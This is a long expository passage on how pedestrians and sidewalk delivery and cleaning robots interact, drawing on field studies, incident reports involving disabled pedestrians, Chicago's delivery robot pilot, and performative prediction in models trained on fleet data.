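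A place's purpose is the hardest of the three to learn from recorded paths because it explains why people are standing still. The man outside the toilets, for example, left almost no path to record. Marking the doorway on a simple map as a place where the robot must never stop would probably have prevented the worst of that episode. A map is less useful at a gate or beside a café, where a queue may cross the hall at noon and disappear by 12:30. The robot would need to combine fixed rules about doors with current information about what people are doing.

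### At a train station

Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2022) studied a large commercial cleaning robot at a train station. Brown and colleagues describe the study's subject as "coexistence" between the robot and the people around it, including how passers-by noticed the robot and moved out of its way. Babel and her co-authors set out to cover the full range of reactions, so their study is a better source than the airport research on the kinds of encounter a cleaning robot has. The airport researchers picked clips that would be useful for design, and these show in more detail how a few encounters went wrong.

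Both robots worked in places where many people were passing through, often with luggage and a departure to catch. Stepping around a cleaning robot may delay a traveller by only a second or two. Neither study can show whether people thought they should give way to the robot, since they might also have stepped around a human cleaner. To find out, researchers could compare reactions to a human cleaner and a robot covering the same stretch of floor, then ask travellers who should have given way.

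### Who keeps the robots out of trouble

The airport considered its robots a success. They saved the cleaners time by mopping large areas, and the airport liked the modern image they gave it.

Staff still had to sweep under benches, where the machines couldn't reach, and sometimes cleaned areas again after a robot had cleaned them. They also moved the robots between areas, called the manufacturer when one malfunctioned, and took manual control when a robot got too close to people. Brown and colleagues argue that the robots changed the cleaners' work more than they reduced it.

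This supervision also affects what the recordings can show about safety. When a cleaner steers a robot away from a crowded gate, the cleaner prevents the worst part of the encounter, but someone reading only a log of collisions would credit the robot. An airport running the same robots and software with fewer staff could have more trouble. Brown and colleagues expect the small delays to matter more as robots become common, because travellers who can easily walk around one robot may have less room to get around several.

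## Field experiments with robots that researchers controlled

The researchers at the airport could film the cleaning robots but couldn't change how they drove, so when a robot stopped in front of a mother and child, they couldn't find out what would have happened if it had kept going. Researchers who bring their own robot to a public place can test both responses.

Suppose a robot crosses a square all afternoon, switching every ten minutes between two ways of driving. In one, it slows down whenever someone comes near. In the other, it holds its speed and brakes only to prevent a crash. Much the same mix of people walks past each time. If 50 in 100 people step aside when the robot slows down and 70 in 100 when it holds its speed, its driving probably caused the difference. The Flagstaff video can't support such a conclusion, because nobody knows how many pedestrians would have stepped aside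 if the robots had driven differently.

The frequent switching matters. If the robot held its speed only at lunchtime, a hurried lunchtime crowd could produce the same gap.

### What a hidden operator changes

In Delft, Aachen, Utrecht and New York, hidden operators steered the robots. An operator can see that a man is running for a bus or that two friends are about to hug, and steer accordingly without formulating a rule. The operators in the Taiwanese hallway kept slowing down for volunteers although nobody had told them to. When a Wizard-of-Oz robot passes people smoothly, it is partly because the operator has a lifetime of practice as a pedestrian, so software might not do as well.

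Researchers also choose where to hold the experiment. Liang and colleagues point out that the choices of robot and site depend on each other, since a robot with small wheels would struggle on a cobbled square but might do well on a museum's marble floor. Sensible teams pick sites their robot can handle, which probably makes public space look easier for robots than it is. Cheon and Shin contrast such experiments, which often use prototypes on short stretches of ground, with commercial robots whose routes researchers don't control.

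The visits are also usually short. A pedestrian may meet the robot only once, for a few seconds. In that case, the experiment measures how people treat something unfamiliar, when any novelty effect is strongest.

### Delft, Aachen and Utrecht

For *Sharing the Sidewalk*, Vroon and colleagues staged a delivery robot in the Dutch city of Delft and deliberately had it ignore the people around it. This tended to cause conflicts, and people had to move out of its way. In general, people watched the robot, took pictures of it or avoided it altogether.

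While the robot was ignoring people, an encounter ended without a collision only if the pedestrian avoided the robot or the operator braked at the last moment. Pedestrians can do all the avoiding when they have to, so a robot that follows no social norms might still have a low collision rate.

*Sharing the Sidewalk* interprets the Delft results as a sign that people are fairly adaptable, but acknowledges that novelty may explain some of their reactions. However, coping with a robot the first time you meet it is different from changing your habits. To see habits change, the researchers would have had to watch the same people meet the robot over a period of weeks.

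In *Field observation*, Abrams, Platte and Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2020) studied pedestrians who met a remotely controlled delivery robot in Aachen, Germany. Some children were curious about it. An older couple said that the robot shouldn't be allowed there. They objected to its presence, so better driving wouldn't have answered their objection. Their remark is some evidence of a normative expectation, but it comes from only one couple.

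In a Utrecht study, many pedestrians paid the robot no attention, while others, including some dog owners struggling to control their animals, hurried away from it. Motion tracking would record a dog owner's retreat as a sharp detour, which a researcher might attribute to fear of the robot. A policy trained on those tracks would learn to expect people to hurry away from the robot.

In *Encounters with a seemingly autonomous sidewalk delivery vehicle*, Hardeman (2021) held 28 interviews with 46 pedestrians straight after they had unexpectedly met the robot on a footpath. Very few had felt physically or emotionally threatened, and most accepted that such robots exist. Their complaints were mainly about job losses and the general direction of technology. But they disagreed about how the robot should behave and who should have priority.

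This disagreement is more informative about social norms than the lack of fear is. These pedestrians seem unlikely to have already shared a norm about a robot that most of them had just encountered. The disagreement doesn't rule out a norm, though, because people can follow one even when they are wrong about what others expect.

Another Utrecht thesis, *Investigating pedestrian-robot interaction in a context manipulation experiment*, varied the robot's apparent purpose. Pedestrians passed either a garbage-cleaning robot or one with no clear function, both stationary, and were more likely to ignore the garbage-cleaning robot. Women were also more likely than men to ignore a robot. The thesis recommends that companies make a robot's job obvious to reduce both interference with the robot and distraction for pedestrians.

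The advice makes sense for a parked robot, but people who ignore a moving robot also don't get out of its way. Giving a robot a clear function might lead fewer people to play with it and cause more near misses. An experiment with a stationary robot can't measure which effect is larger.

### Two trash barrels in New York

*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) reports 20 hours of trials with two rolling trash barrels in plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn. In *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025) analysed ten hours at Astor Place in Manhattan, spread over two weeks in September and October 2022.

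The team first proposed robotic chairs that would invite people to sit, but moving chairs could have been a safety hazard. The plaza's owner thought trash barrels would be ideal, because people tended to leave rubbish on the tables even with a bin nearby. Each robot was a 32-gallon barrel, about 120 litres, on a base driven by a recycled hoverboard. The grey barrel took ordinary rubbish and the blue one recycling, and each had a camera above its rim. Two members of the laboratory sat near the edge of the seating area and drove the robots with joysticks. The team put up no signs, and an interviewer approached people only after they had interacted with a robot.

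The operators had instructions to keep the robots "socially appropriate", which meant not hitting tables or passers-by, not speeding up towards anyone at close range, and responding to people's requests. They could also offer a barrel to someone taking the last bite of a burger. Otherwise they improvised. An engineer could turn the ban on speeding up into a hand-written rule fairly easily. Responding to requests is much harder to program, because people made them by waving, whistling, holding up trash and talking to the barrels.

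Bu and colleagues controlled the robots but did not compare different ways of driving them. The operators adjusted to each person they met, so good steering could have caused a friendly reaction, or the operator could have steered towards someone who already looked friendly. Knowing who drove the robots is an advantage, but the study can't show which behaviour caused which reaction.

The researchers identified 274 interactions, or about one every two minutes. Many people read meaning into movements that nobody had intended. When bumpy ground made a barrel wobble, people who had asked it a question took the wobble as a yes. One girl threw in her trash, saw the barrel pause and asked, "No?", as if it had refused her, although a technical problem had caused the delay. When one barrel got stuck and the other bumped it free, another girl wondered whether they were fighting.

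As in the halting problem, people misread the robots, even though humans were driving them. The operators' social skill helped them decide where to go, but they could express it only through the movements of a trash barrel.

People also learned from one another. After the girl asked about the fight, a woman who had used the barrels earlier brought over some trash. She announced that the robot was a trash can, asked it if she could put her trash in, took its approach as a yes and thanked it. On her previous visit, she hadn't waited for an answer. Bu and colleagues think she was demonstrating the robot to the girl, although the two never spoke.

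If so, the girl learned what at least one other person did with the robots, which is how an empirical expectation might begin. She learned it in less than an afternoon because she could copy a confident stranger. But the woman was showing how to use a trash can, which would not have taught the girl who should give way when a robot and a pedestrian meet.

The team also interviewed 65 individuals or groups. Interviewees discussed how the robots looked and moved, but also who had put them there, what they were for and what would happen to people's jobs. Fourteen people raised privacy concerns about the cameras. A French couple thought the robots were a prank and played along, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how they would treat a robot they believed was working.

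One man followed the grey barrel robot, asking passers-by who was responsible for it. When a pedestrian said, "I love them," the man pulled the robot over. The researchers assume that he associated the robots with surveillance, but the motor drowned out most of what he said. If they are right, he was angry at whoever had sent the robot, and keeping a more comfortable distance from him would not have helped. A reward model could not have represented his objection, because the objection applied to every movement the robot could make.

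### Asking people to move or help

The robots in Seoul play a recorded request to let them pass, and people consistently made way. Someone with a robot waiting behind them may move anyway, so this doesn't prove that the request works. To measure its effect, researchers would need to play the recording on some trips and have the robot wait silently on others.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 90 of 100 people move within five seconds when the robot plays the recording, and 80 of 100 move within five seconds when it waits silently. The request would then account for only ten of the 90. Without the silent trips, an engineer reading the robot's log would see a 90 percent success rate and might conclude that the recording was very persuasive. A third set of trips with a car horn would help show whether people respond to the words or just to a noise.

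Researchers have used this kind of comparison to study whether people help stuck robots. *Sharing the Sidewalk* describes a Wizard-of-Oz study in which passers-by were more likely to help a robot that asked aloud and was moving, which indicated that it was stuck but still trying. Some people felt more empathy for a robot that beeped. The summary doesn't give the size of the effect or separate the effect of the words from that of the movement.

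People who empathize with a robot may still not help it if they don't know what it needs. In New York, the two barrels were moving while one was stuck, which looked like a fight. A spoken request would have made the need clear, as the "HELP ME" display on the Pittsburgh robots probably did.

*Sharing the Sidewalk* reviews other research that also suggests movement alone is a weak signal. People did not always understand why a robot backed off or moved out of the way. They preferred displays with text and detailed graphics to lights alone, although flashing lights were easier to interpret when they worked like a car's turn signals. A robot that has learned to back away from people as a courtesy may therefore confuse them.

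*From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024) looked for ways a stuck robot could ask for help without words. In four focus groups, 17 participants acted out encounters as both robots and pedestrians. Their strategies included addressing a particular bystander, hinting at the robot's goal and displaying emotion. Role-play is an easy way to find ideas, but people who have agreed to act as pedestrians can't show how many strangers would stop. NPR's *researchers released robot trash cans in nyc* (2023) reported that at Astor Place, some people helped when the barrels got stuck and others kicked them away.

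Help that a robot asks for is also weaker evidence of a norm about robots than unprompted help, like that in the Tallinn snow. People already think it rude to ignore someone who asks politely for a small favour, and they may extend this courtesy to a talking robot without believing that people ought to help robots in general.

### Whether laboratory results hold in public

Laboratory studies often rank one behaviour above another. The Toyota employees, for example, preferred a robot that moved aside early to one that stopped. But they were not hurrying to catch a train, and a company choosing a policy needs to know whether people in a hurry would have the same preference.

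In *Human-Robot Interaction in Urban Areas*, a hidden operator drove a logistics robot along a fixed outdoor route of varying width. The robot's sensors recorded how close people came, and an accompanying observer noted when the robot blocked someone or made them change direction. As in laboratory studies, people left less room at the robot's side than when they approached it head-on. The smallest distance they kept was also related to pedestrian density.

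This is encouraging for engineers who use different front and side distances, but it isn't evidence of a norm. A robot coming straight at someone is more likely to hit them than one passing alongside, so people have a reason to leave more room in front regardless of what others expect. The wide and narrow stretches were also in different places, so any difference in the distance people kept could be due to the width or to something else, such as a busy doorway nearby.

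The trials by Guo and colleagues are closer to a public test of navigation algorithms. Their learned system scored highest for social compliance in simulation. It also completed the most runs on a physical robot, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance.

But by that measure, a system that kept going while people jumped aside would have scored higher than one that waited for them and ran out of time, though pedestrians might prefer the one that waited. In *PopNavShift*, the controller that completed the most runs also delayed pedestrians the most.

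### Dividing the credit for a smooth pass

In the hallway experiments by Goyal and colleagues, volunteers did most of the avoiding. When the robot in Delft ignored people, they still found ways around it. Starship's robots in Flagstaff did more to avoid people, but mostly by braking, while pedestrians did most of the swerving. People therefore seem to provide most of the sideways movement needed to pass, and a robot that adjusts to them mainly gives them more time.

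None of these studies shows how much a learned norm adds, because people drove the Wizard-of-Oz robots, Goyal and colleagues used hand-written rules, and Starship's policy isn't public. The missing experiment would measure one learned policy first in a laboratory and then in public, with the same software on the same robot.

In the laboratory, volunteers would compare the learned policy with a simple hand-written one that drives straight and stops only to prevent a collision. On the street, the robot would switch between the two policies every few minutes. Cameras would need to cover enough ground to record people who change course 15 metres away. The researchers would also film someone pushing a cart of the same size, to find out how much room people make for any bulky object.

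If 65 percent of pedestrians stepped aside for the simple policy and 50 percent for the learned one, the team would need about 170 encounters with each policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The New York barrels had 274 interactions in ten hours, so a few weeks of afternoons would probably be enough. However, friends walking together react together, so they provide less information than the same number of strangers.

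If both policies had equally few collisions but people stepped aside less often for the learned one, the robot would have taken over some of the work of avoiding collisions. If people stepped aside equally often for both, the volunteers' preference in the laboratory, however strong, would have made no visible difference to who gave way. The team would then have to keep the robot running on the same street and repeat the test a few months later, because regular commuters might by then have stopped making room for either version, or started making room without looking up.

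## Incident reports and the testimony of disabled pedestrians

Researchers who count how many people step aside for a robot can't learn much about those who are unable to. Someone in a wheelchair may need more room than the sidewalk has, and someone who is blind may not know that a robot is there. None of the corridor studies reported testing anyone in either situation, so most of the evidence comes from incident reports, news coverage and people's own accounts.

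An incident report can show that a failure is possible and, if there is video, how it unfolded, but not how often it happens. Collecting reports in one place doesn't solve this problem. The AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics* page lists three incidents, in which the company's robots drove through a taped-off crime scene, collided with a Waymo robotaxi and broke a bus shelter. The page doesn't include a collision with a man on a mobility scooter, although his video had more than 26 million views within two weeks.

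### The West Hollywood collision

Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, walks short distances on crutches and uses a mobility scooter for longer ones. On 12 September 2025 he was riding along a sidewalk in West Hollywood, filming on his phone, and wanted to get past a Serve robot.

KABC's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025) quotes the man's account. He said the robot kept blocking him, and when he finally got past, it cut in front of him and stopped, and his scooter ran into the back of it. Then the robot backed into him. He later said that the scooter had been malfunctioning ever since.

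Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy*, reprinted from the Los Angeles Times, includes Serve's explanation. Serve said that a safety system designed to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield to them had instead made the robot get in Chaney's way. It said the robot then sensed a person close by and came to a full stop, its "fail-safe state", while Chaney was accelerating to get around it. The two accounts agree up to the stop, but Serve's doesn't mention the robot reversing.

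A robot that is trying to yield can block someone if its forecasts are wrong or late. Suppose the robot predicts that Chaney will pass on the left, so it moves right to let him through. But he has seen it on the left and is already steering right. The robot then makes a new forecast and moves left, just as he gives up on the right and tries the left. Two pedestrians sometimes do this too, but one of them soon stops and waves the other past. Serve hasn't released the robot's data, so this is only one possible mechanism, but it would fit Chaney's description: "Everywhere that I moved, it blocks".

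Serve uses trained models to predict where people will go, so the faulty prediction probably came from a learned part of the software. Mobility scooters turn in arcs and can't sidestep, and a model trained mostly on people on foot could easily misjudge one. Serve says it designs and tests its robots to navigate around mobility devices, but doesn't say how many of them were in its training data. The norm that the robot should yield to the person was a good one, whether Serve's engineers wrote it or the software learned it, but the robot applied it to a wrong prediction.

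The public disagreed about who was at fault. On a television station's post about the video, a comment siding with the robot received more than 2,900 likes, and others accused Chaney of crashing on purpose for a payout. He also received death threats. On his own TikTok account, the most popular comments blamed the company, and one with more than 7,300 likes objected to corporations using taxpayer-funded sidewalks. Thousands of people endorsed these judgements about how people and robots should behave. But the commenters on Chaney's account were probably more sympathetic to him from the start, so the totals can't show which view is more common.

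### When a full stop is unsafe

Engineers treat standing still as the safe response because a stationary robot can't drive into anyone. This works if the person it meets can also stop or get around it.

Suppose a robot is travelling at 2 metres a second with a mobility scooter behind it at the same speed. Serve's robots brake at about half the acceleration of gravity, so the robot stops within about 40 centimetres. If the rider takes a second to react, the scooter covers 2 metres before it begins to slow. If it then brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs another 1.3 metres. To avoid a collision, the scooter must have been at least about 2.9 metres behind when the robot began to brake.

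A person walking behind the robot at 1.4 metres a second, with the same reaction time, would need a gap of only about 1.4 metres if they could stop as sharply as the robot does. They could also twist sideways or throw out an arm for balance, as the pedestrian behind the braking robot in England did. The reaction time and the scooter's braking rate in this example are assumptions, but a rider has hardly any gap when a robot they have just overtaken cuts across their path. It might have been safer for Chaney if the robot had slowed gradually in a straight line rather than yielding or stopping.

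The robot can remain a barrier even after everyone has stopped. A robot as wide as Starship's in the middle of a 1.5-metre sidewalk leaves about 46 centimetres on each side. Most walkers can turn their shoulders and squeeze through, but a wheelchair 65 centimetres wide can't. If the robot stops at one edge instead, it leaves 93 centimetres, enough for the wheelchair. Under a rule that only covers when to stop, both positions would count as equally safe.

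### A robot on the kerb ramp in Pittsburgh

Emily Ackerman was a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh when Starship was testing its robots there. She uses a power wheelchair, so she needs a kerb ramp, the short slope at a crossing, to get from the road to the sidewalk. In *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019), she describes crossing Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street, and finding a robot motionless on the ramp on the far side.

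The robot didn't cross with the other pedestrians, and it didn't move when Ackerman reached it just before the signal changed. "I found myself sitting in the street as the traffic light turned green," she wrote. She managed to squeeze past it onto the sidewalk. Earlier that month, a Starship robot had blocked another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, on a sidewalk, according to The Spoon.

Ackerman posted about the encounter on 21 October 2019. The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* reports that the university suspended testing less than two hours later, and that Starship replied it was "urgently looking into this matter". The company reviewed video of the encounter, apologised and resumed testing that Friday. A later Axios article, *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*, describes the ramp as partially blocked. This is consistent with Ackerman's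 account, since a partially blocked ramp can be passable on foot but too narrow for a wheelchair.

Ackerman suggested in her posts that the robot was waiting until it sensed a safe time to cross. If so, it was waiting to avoid cars, and most people would approve of that. But people who wait at the kerb also clear the ramp when they see a wheelchair coming, because they know what the ramp is for. The robot either lacked this knowledge or didn't act on it. The other pedestrians could step up onto the kerb beside the robot, so a count of collisions would have missed the problem.

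### Chicago's pilot and its three counts

In July 2022, Chicago's mayor, Lori Lightfoot, introduced an ordinance to let companies test delivery robots under temporary permits limited to specific zones. The city's transportation commissioner wanted to know whether the robots could replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022). The council approved the pilot that year.

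Coco Robotics, a Los Angeles delivery company, put its first robots on Chicago's sidewalks in late 2024, and Serve followed with 50 in September 2025. By February 2026 each company had about 50 robots in the city, according to WBEZ's *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026). A person monitors each Coco robot remotely at all times, while Serve's robots mostly drive themselves. The permits require both companies to report injuries, and two city departments review their monthly reports.

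The commissioner's test is demanding because it covers inconvenience as well as injury. Josh Robertson, a resident of Lincoln Park, liked the idea of the robots until one came towards his family with its headlights on. "We instinctively got out of its way," he told CBS News in *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. He thought this was how people respond to vehicles, and that they shouldn't have to do it on a sidewalk. In the Flagstaff study, this encounter would have counted only as pedestrians taking evasive action.

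He started a petition to pause the pilot until the city had published safety and accessibility data and held a public hearing. The petition includes an optional form for describing incidents. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) put the number of reports at over 350 by 8 December 2025, and WBEZ put it at around 850 two months later.

The companies' count for 2025 was far lower. GovTech's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, reprinted from the Chicago Tribune, says they reported just a handful of safety incidents in nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles. If a handful means five, that is about one incident every 6,000 miles, compared with one every 86 miles if all 350 of the petition's reports described separate events from those same miles.

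Both rates are unreliable. People who dislike the robots are more likely to find the petition, and several may report the same event. Most of the complaints are about robots stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. The companies may not consider that a safety incident, and a robot that makes a wheelchair user turn back might record only a short wait. The companies' count also includes harm to the robots. One Coco robot ended up in a canal, and someone flipped over three of Serve's.

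The two sets of records can describe the same injury differently. A 33-year-old man told the Tribune that he tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve said he had "simply walked away" with no visible marks, though it later processed a claim for him. CBS News reported that Anthony Jonas stumbled over a robot as he turned a corner and cut his eyelid on the flag meant to make the robot easier to see. The two reports may well be about the same man, in which case counting them separately would record one incident as two.

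In December 2025 Chicago added delivery robots as a category on 311, its non-emergency complaint line. When the council approved the pilot, Grocery Dive reported that the city planned to use such complaints in a mid-pilot assessment. A 311 total would include complaints from people who had never heard of the petition, but WBEZ's coverage in February and March 2026 gives only the petition's figures. The total would also need checking for duplicates, because the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of 311 Service Request Process* (2026) found that the city classified them inconsistently. To calculate a complaint rate, the city would need the robots' mileage in each neighbourhood, and preferably the number of people they had passed.

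### Two bus shelters and a crowded running route

On 22 March 2026, a Serve robot drove into the glass side of a bus shelter in West Town and shattered it. Two days later a Coco robot smashed another shelter about two miles away. Nobody was hurt, but Robertson pointed out that somebody could have been standing behind the glass.

GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had failed at once. The company uses several kinds of sensor so that others can detect what one misses. If each of three sensors misses an obstacle once in 100 approaches and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same obstacle once in a million approaches. If they all fail for the same reason, such as clean glass in dull light, all three will miss it once in 100, and the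 second and third sensors add no protection. The Tribune's witness put the crash in the morning, while the later article put it at about four in the afternoon, so it is hard to judge whether the light contributed.

Carl Hansen, who leads Coco's government relations and safety work, said that weak light had made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and that a remote operator then decided to steer around one of the shelter's posts by going through the shelter. Hansen called it the first collision of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. Because that is only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 180,000 miles to one in 40 million. Hansen's figure also covers only collisions with structures, not with people.

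On Monday 31 August, a woman running in Lincoln Park filmed a cluster of Coco robots filling the sidewalk. Coco told ABC7 Chicago that a deployment error had made several robots reroute at once as they left their station, and that it had cleared them within minutes (*Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026). Each robot may have behaved as it would have alone. An experiment with one robot in a corridor could not reveal this failure, because it took several robots to block the sidewalk.

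### Which failures concern norms

These incidents have different causes. In a perception failure, the robot doesn't detect something. In a prediction failure, it detects a person but misjudges what they will do. In misplaced conduct, it does something that would be acceptable elsewhere, such as waiting, in a spot where this causes harm. Fleet failures come from how a company dispatches and routes its robots.

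| Incident | Kind of failure | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| Serve robot in West Town | Perception | Robots slow down near bus shelters |
| Second bus shelter, Coco | Perception, then an operator's misplaced choice of route | Operators must never drive through shelters; extra training |
| Chaney, Serve | Prediction, then a misplaced stop | Promised improvements to navigation |
| Ackerman, Starship | Misplaced conduct | Mapped routes leave extra space at crosswalks |
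| Lincoln Park cluster, Coco | Fleet operation | New routing safeguards |

Better norms would not have prevented the first bus shelter crash, because a robot that can't detect glass will hit it whatever its policy. The Coco operator presumably knew that people stand inside bus shelters and drove the robot into one anyway, so that crash isn't evidence against a learned norm either. A rule against blocking the sidewalk might have helped in Lincoln Park, but only if the robots had applied it to the whole group.

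In the Chaney and Ackerman cases, people would have expected a human to behave differently. Ackerman's is the clearer example, since people would immediately complain about someone who stayed on a kerb ramp while a wheelchair user sat in traffic. Starship fixed the problem by changing its maps, which suggests that the waiting place came from a planned route rather than anything the robot had learned about people. After the incident, FreightWaves interviewed the accessibility researcher Anat Caspi for *Socializing the autonomous robot*, and she wanted companies to socialise their robots better. But more practice among pedestrians might not have helped if the map kept sending the robot to the ramp.

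In October 2025, a delivery robot made by Avride hit a cyclist in a Jersey City bike lane, leaving him with a concussion and a broken collarbone. The robot then appeared to leave the scene until a bystander stopped it, according to NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's resource centre for cycling and walking. People expect anyone who injures a stranger to stay, and the law generally requires drivers to. A robot that resumes its route once the way is clear would break both rules, even if it passed people correctly. A full stop, which endangered Chaney, would have been the right response here.

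### People who cannot step aside

Disabled pedestrians often can't move aside for robots as much as the volunteers in the hallway tests did. A wheelchair user needs a smooth surface wide enough for the chair, and on some blocks the nearest way off the sidewalk is a ramp at the corner. Someone using crutches or a walking frame can step aside only slowly, and may fall if they change direction abruptly. In Chicago, Robertson said that people who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches had all reported problems with the robots.

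Researchers interviewed ten people with motor disabilities for a research poster that the US National Science Foundation's archive summarises alongside *Sharing the Sidewalk*. The interviewees already had to deal with poor ramps and inconsiderate people, and robots could add to both problems. They described how they would have to adapt to robots on the sidewalk. They also doubted that a robot would accommodate them as well as it did people on foot, and worried about the consequences if it didn't. They discussed how they would want to communicate with a robot in ordinary use and when it had broken down.

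Ten interviews are too few to show how common these worries are, and some of the conflicts were ones the interviewees foresaw but hadn't experienced. But several of their concerns match what happened to Chaney and Ackerman. Engineers could use these concerns to choose which situations to test, such as a wheelchair user encountering a broken-down robot where the sidewalk narrows.

Preference learning could miss these needs even if disabled people took part. Suppose that 98 of 100 volunteers walk unaided and prefer a robot that stops where it is, while two use wheelchairs and prefer one that backs out of the way. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, stopping would score 3.9 points higher than backing away. These scores fit the group's choices closely but give the wrong answer for both wheelchair users every time. Recruiting more volunteers in the same proportions wouldn't change the result. Engineers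 could train the model to take mobility aids into account, or write a fixed rule requiring the robot to always leave a wheelchair's width free.

Blind pedestrians face a further difficulty, because they may not know what is in front of them. In *The robots occupying our sidewalks*, Haben Girma, a deafblind disability rights lawyer, describes meeting a delivery robot while walking with her guide dog, Mylo. She stopped and turned around, apparently to find out what it would do. The robot stopped about 30 centimetres from the dog's nose. Girma hoped it would recognise a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed where it was. Mylo tensed, then sat down.

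Girma and the robot had both stopped, each waiting for the other to move. Sighted people often misread a stopped robot too, but they can see where it is and look for a gap. A light, a written message or a recorded voice like the one in Seoul wouldn't have helped Girma. If the robot had backed away and left a clear path, she wouldn't have needed to interpret a signal.

Girma had a single encounter, which she had partly staged. A proper study would recruit both white cane users and guide dog users, since a cane may touch a robot only a step or so before its user does. It would have to measure whether participants touched the robot, whether they could find a way around it, and how long that took.

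Some people without a disability can't move aside easily either. Ainsley Harris, a mother in Lincoln Park, told WBEZ that she goes out with a stroller, a labradoodle and a young child on a bicycle. She has to move all of them to make room for a robot. She had found the robots "kind of cute" until there were more of them on her neighbourhood's narrow sidewalks.

### What companies and cities did next

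Most of the companies' remedies address only the incident that prompted them. Slowing down near bus shelters makes another broken pane less likely, but does nothing for someone who meets a robot beside a glass shopfront. Chaney made a broader proposal, asking Serve to set up an accessibility council through which disabled people could raise problems with the company. Serve apologised for falling short and promised improvements, but did not specify them.

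Starship's remedy of leaving extra space at crosswalks is more specific, but it depends on the company's maps. Starship has since left American campuses, and some universities are looking for replacements. Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts expects robot deliveries from another company in summer 2027 (*An Update on Starship Food Delivery Robots*). Unless universities make kerb ramp access a condition of the contract, Starship's successors may have to learn about the ramps for themselves.

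Cities have responded less uniformly. Toronto banned delivery robots from sidewalks and bike lanes in 2021, and San Francisco restricts them. In Chicago, Alderman Daniel La Spata asked 1st Ward residents whether the robot companies should expand there, and 83.7 percent of respondents strongly disagreed with expansion. In February 2026 he refused the expansion but let Coco keep its existing area. People with strong opinions are more likely to answer such a survey, but the responses would have to be very skewed to hide majority support.

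After the shelter crashes, Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what needed to improve. The companies had to pay for the repairs, and the city let the pilot continue. Kashani argued that robots make Chicago safer because every robot delivery replaces a car trip. Bicycle couriers also deliver food in the city, so not every robot delivery does, but replacing even some car trips could prevent injuries that no sidewalk complaint would record. To judge the tradeoff, the city would need to know how many car trips the robots had replaced and whom they had inconvenienced.

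In early December 2026, Serve expanded to three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). The pilot will end in May 2027 unless the council acts.

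## Models of a robot that learns from people who have adapted to it

Delivery robots sent into a new neighbourhood record how people behave around them, and companies want to use these recordings to improve the robots' software. But by the time a fleet has collected much data, many of the people recorded may have got used to stepping aside for the robots. Pedestrians in Seoul still did so after more than a year. The recordings then show how people treat that robot, which may differ from how they treat one another. If engineers fit the next policy to these recordings, it could come to depend on people making way.

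### What companies say about fleet data

Starship Technologies says its robots have driven more than 22 million kilometres and made about 200 million road crossings, and that each crossing feeds "a continuous learning loop". RTIH's *Starship Technologies pulls delivery robots from US campuses* reports that the company, on leaving the campuses, credited them with "real-world delivery data that no lab could provide". Kashani, the chief executive of Serve Robotics, told investors that "Physical AI improves with real-world data", and the company expects this cycle of improvement to run from city sidewalks to hospital corridors.

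Coco has been the most explicit about what it wants to learn. In *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy*, Zhou (2025), the company's chief AI scientist, writes that its fleet can turn experience of city navigation into "robot intelligence". Coco Robotics' *Autonomy at Coco* describes the aim as end-to-end navigation policies, which would learn the whole process from sensing to movement directly from data.

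These promotional statements don't explain how the companies treat recordings of people making way for robots. A model that recognises kerbs can safely learn from fleet data, because a kerb looks the same however pedestrians behave. The risk is in forecasts of where people will walk and in decisions about who goes first. A further complication is that much of Coco's older data presumably shows remote operators driving among people who had adapted to them, since the company describes its latest robot as a shift away from "human-guided robotics".

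### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops the mathematics of models that change the data they are later trained on. In one example, a bank predicts that a borrower will probably default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the borrower defaults, the bank's records make the prediction look accurate.

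Suppose θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce once the model is in use. Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed. Here they depend on θ, so there are two different things an engineer might look for:

stable model: the θ* that has the lowest average error on D(θ*)

best model: the θ for which the average error of θ on D(θ) is lowest

A model is stable if refitting it to the latest data gives the same model back. The best model has the lowest error after people have responded to it. To find it, an engineer has to know how people would respond to models nobody has tried.

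Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. With numbers chosen for illustration, the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time if the forecaster says 50, and each extra point in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. A forecaster who sees 70 percent heads then predicts 70, which raises the chance to 74. Predicting 74 raises it to 74.8, and repeated refitting settles at 75, the stable model, where the forecast matches the true chance. But if the aim is to minimise the squared error on each toss, the best forecast is about 83. This overstates the true chance, which is then about 77 percent, but making the coin more predictable reduces the error by more than the overstatement adds.

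Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) distinguishes learning from steering. A model can reduce its error by learning, which means fitting people's present behaviour, or by steering, which means pushing them towards behaviour it can predict more accurately. A robot that drives on the assumption that people will step aside could do both.

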